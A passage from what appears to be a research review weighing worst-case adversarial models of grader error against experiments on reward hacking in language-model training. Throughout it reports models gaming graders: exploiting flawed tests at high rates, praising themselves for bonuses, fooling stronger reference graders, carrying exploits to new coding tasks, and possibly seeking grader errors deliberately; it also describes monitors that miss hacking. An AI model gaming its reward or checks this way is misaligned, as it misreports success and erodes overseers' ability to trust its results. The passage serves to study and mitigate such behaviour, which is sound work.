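| The source of error is hostile | No | Too pessimistic |
| Errors do not persist | No | Vacuous |
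| Exploration continues | Often not | Inapplicable |

In Countdown-Code, every false pass adds 1 to the total corruption. At a hacking rate of 96.3 percent, every 10,000 answers add about 9,630, so the total grows linearly in T, as in the earlier calculation for a learner that settles on an exploitable action. The same flaw did almost no harm to the models that never exploited it, but knowing about the flaw was not enough to predict which models those would be. A corruption budget would therefore have to allow for the worst of these runs.

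Stopping early can keep the total small. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers were when the model didn't have the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward didn't indicate when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

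Bounded error is the easiest assumption to defend, because graders' scores usually have fixed limits. In the experiment with bonuses, the added error was between 0 and 0.5, so the answer with the highest observed reward could be at most 0.5 worse than the best one. The largest measured loss on the medical benchmark was 11.3 points out of 100, or 0.113, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the benchmark differs from the training reward and training may not have reached the highest-scoring answer. In Countdown-Code, the error can be as large as the whole range of rewards, so a bound on the error doesn't rule out any possible loss.

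The size of the error also had little effect on how fast hacking spread. In one run, the rewarded format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the format. The training algorithm, GRPO, probably contributed too. All four of these experiments used it, and it divides differences in reward among answers to the same prompt by their standard deviation, which partly cancels the effect of a larger bonus.

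The assumption about the action space fails if every possible text counts as a separate action. With 100,000 possible tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, there are K = 10^5,000 actions, so a corruption term of KC is meaningless. The errors were much less varied. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false credits into three broad types, each about a third of the total, and these proportions barely changed during training or between graders.

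Deng and colleagues' simulator also suggests that hacking has a simple structure. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result, and it learns how results on one problem change these probabilities for the others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers predicted the median onset of hacking for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training procedures. The average error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs of each procedure. But the simulator needs a detector to label hacks, and a learner that receives only rewards has no such labels. The linear bandit theorems also require features in which the true reward is linear, and none of these experiments identifies such features.

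True reward was fixed in all of these experiments. Arithmetic determines it in Countdown-Code, but in the medical experiment the panel's preference reversed when it no longer used the rubrics, which shows that it can be hard to decide what to measure. The reference grader can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained a model against graders that reason before they score, and its outputs also fooled the stronger grader that was supposed to measure true quality. Measured losses may therefore be too low. If a learner changes what its users want, true reward itself changes, and the comparison requires policy regret.

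None of these graders was hostile. The weak grader wrongly credited 10.3 percent of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 percent, compared with 19.8 and 4.4 percent for science. Most of its errors therefore overstated the reward, whereas the attacks that need only a small corruption budget understate the rewards of good actions. Learners also missed many of the flaws, and a hostile adversary would not use its budget on errors that the learner never encounters. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, reports that hacking was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning on a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit.

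Errors persist and can outlast the grader that caused them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs. The false solutions in Countdown-Code's fine-tuning data had a similar effect. Correcting a grader therefore does not remove what models have already learned from it.

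Exploration can stop on its own. In GRPO, an answer's influence on training depends on the difference between its reward and the average for the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt passes, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt, even if all the passes are false. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models stopped producing correct solutions as they learned to hack.

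More exploration might not help. Deng and colleagues found that reward hacking began earlier when they increased the number of samples per problem. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces. If the grader is fixed, trying that hack again yields no uncorrupted rewards that could correct the error.

### The argument for a worst-case adversary

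A theorem that holds for every adversary also covers every way a learner might search for errors, however capable the learner is. This matters because a more capable learner may produce outputs on which nobody has measured the grader's errors. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) argue in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that a model trained on a proxy reward learns, before any hacking is visible, to predict what the proxy will accept. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could look for errors deliberately instead of finding them by chance.

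Hacking also appears to carry over to new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown-Code, then tested it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3 percent in the original model to 38 percent in the trained one. The model had not trained on these problems, and its exploits differed from those in Countdown-Code. Error rates measured on one task with one model may therefore be poor predictors of the rates for another task or model.

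### The argument against it

A fixed grader does not plan or respond to the learner. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the main worry about AI is a goal that fails to capture what people want, and that pursuing such a goal should still turn out better than malice by an equally capable agent. The paper proposes other reference points, including the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent, a comparison that regret leaves out. In the medical runs with bonuses, the model scored 42.8 before training. Rewarding tone led to a score of 43.2, slightly better than no training but worse than training without a bonus. Rewarding self-praise led to 36.1, so no training would have been better.

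People can also find and repair the errors of a fixed grader. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a false pass from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Hacking fell below 20 percent, and true reward continued to improve. Correct and false passes had earned the same reward, so the penalty made correct passes rank higher. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect false passes, which is simple in this environment but may be difficult elsewhere. Stricter instructions also stopped the hacking, but they reduced true reward to zero.

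Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could tell from training logs when hacking began, without seeing the grader's score before the bonus. Their best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, each missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

Some forms of training make reward hacks easier to remove. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to increase the proxy reward. In three environments with flawed rewards, the resulting instructions usually described the hack in plain language. When another model deleted those passages, proxy reward fell and true reward rose. But in two of the environments, no set of instructions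 reached the proxy reward that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. The researchers also told the editing model which hack to remove and, in most of the experiments, told the second model to look for hacks.

Readable instructions alone do not prevent hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that one change to a production system's instructions raised the grader's approval of the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its task.

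The argument from repair is weaker when repairs cannot keep up with new hacks. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by Anthropic to support the concern that hacks and loopholes are appearing faster than developers can filter or fix them. When Wolf and colleagues retrained a grader between rounds of training, overoptimisation decreased but did not disappear. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that repeated adaptation between a model and its grader can leave both with the same blind spots. Each round of repairs removes the errors that people can see, leaving those that both the grader and its developers miss. The rewards from a repeatedly repaired grader may then come to resemble those from an adversarial one, even though nobody intends to mislead the learner.

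The most damaging results in the theory do not depend on planning, either. In Bogunovic and colleagues' two-world proof, a fixed grader that always underrated the better action would do the same harm as the adversary. This is a worst case because the error affects the better action. A more realistic model could therefore keep each error fixed over time, still assume the worst about which outputs the grader misjudges, and limit how much more common training can make those outputs.
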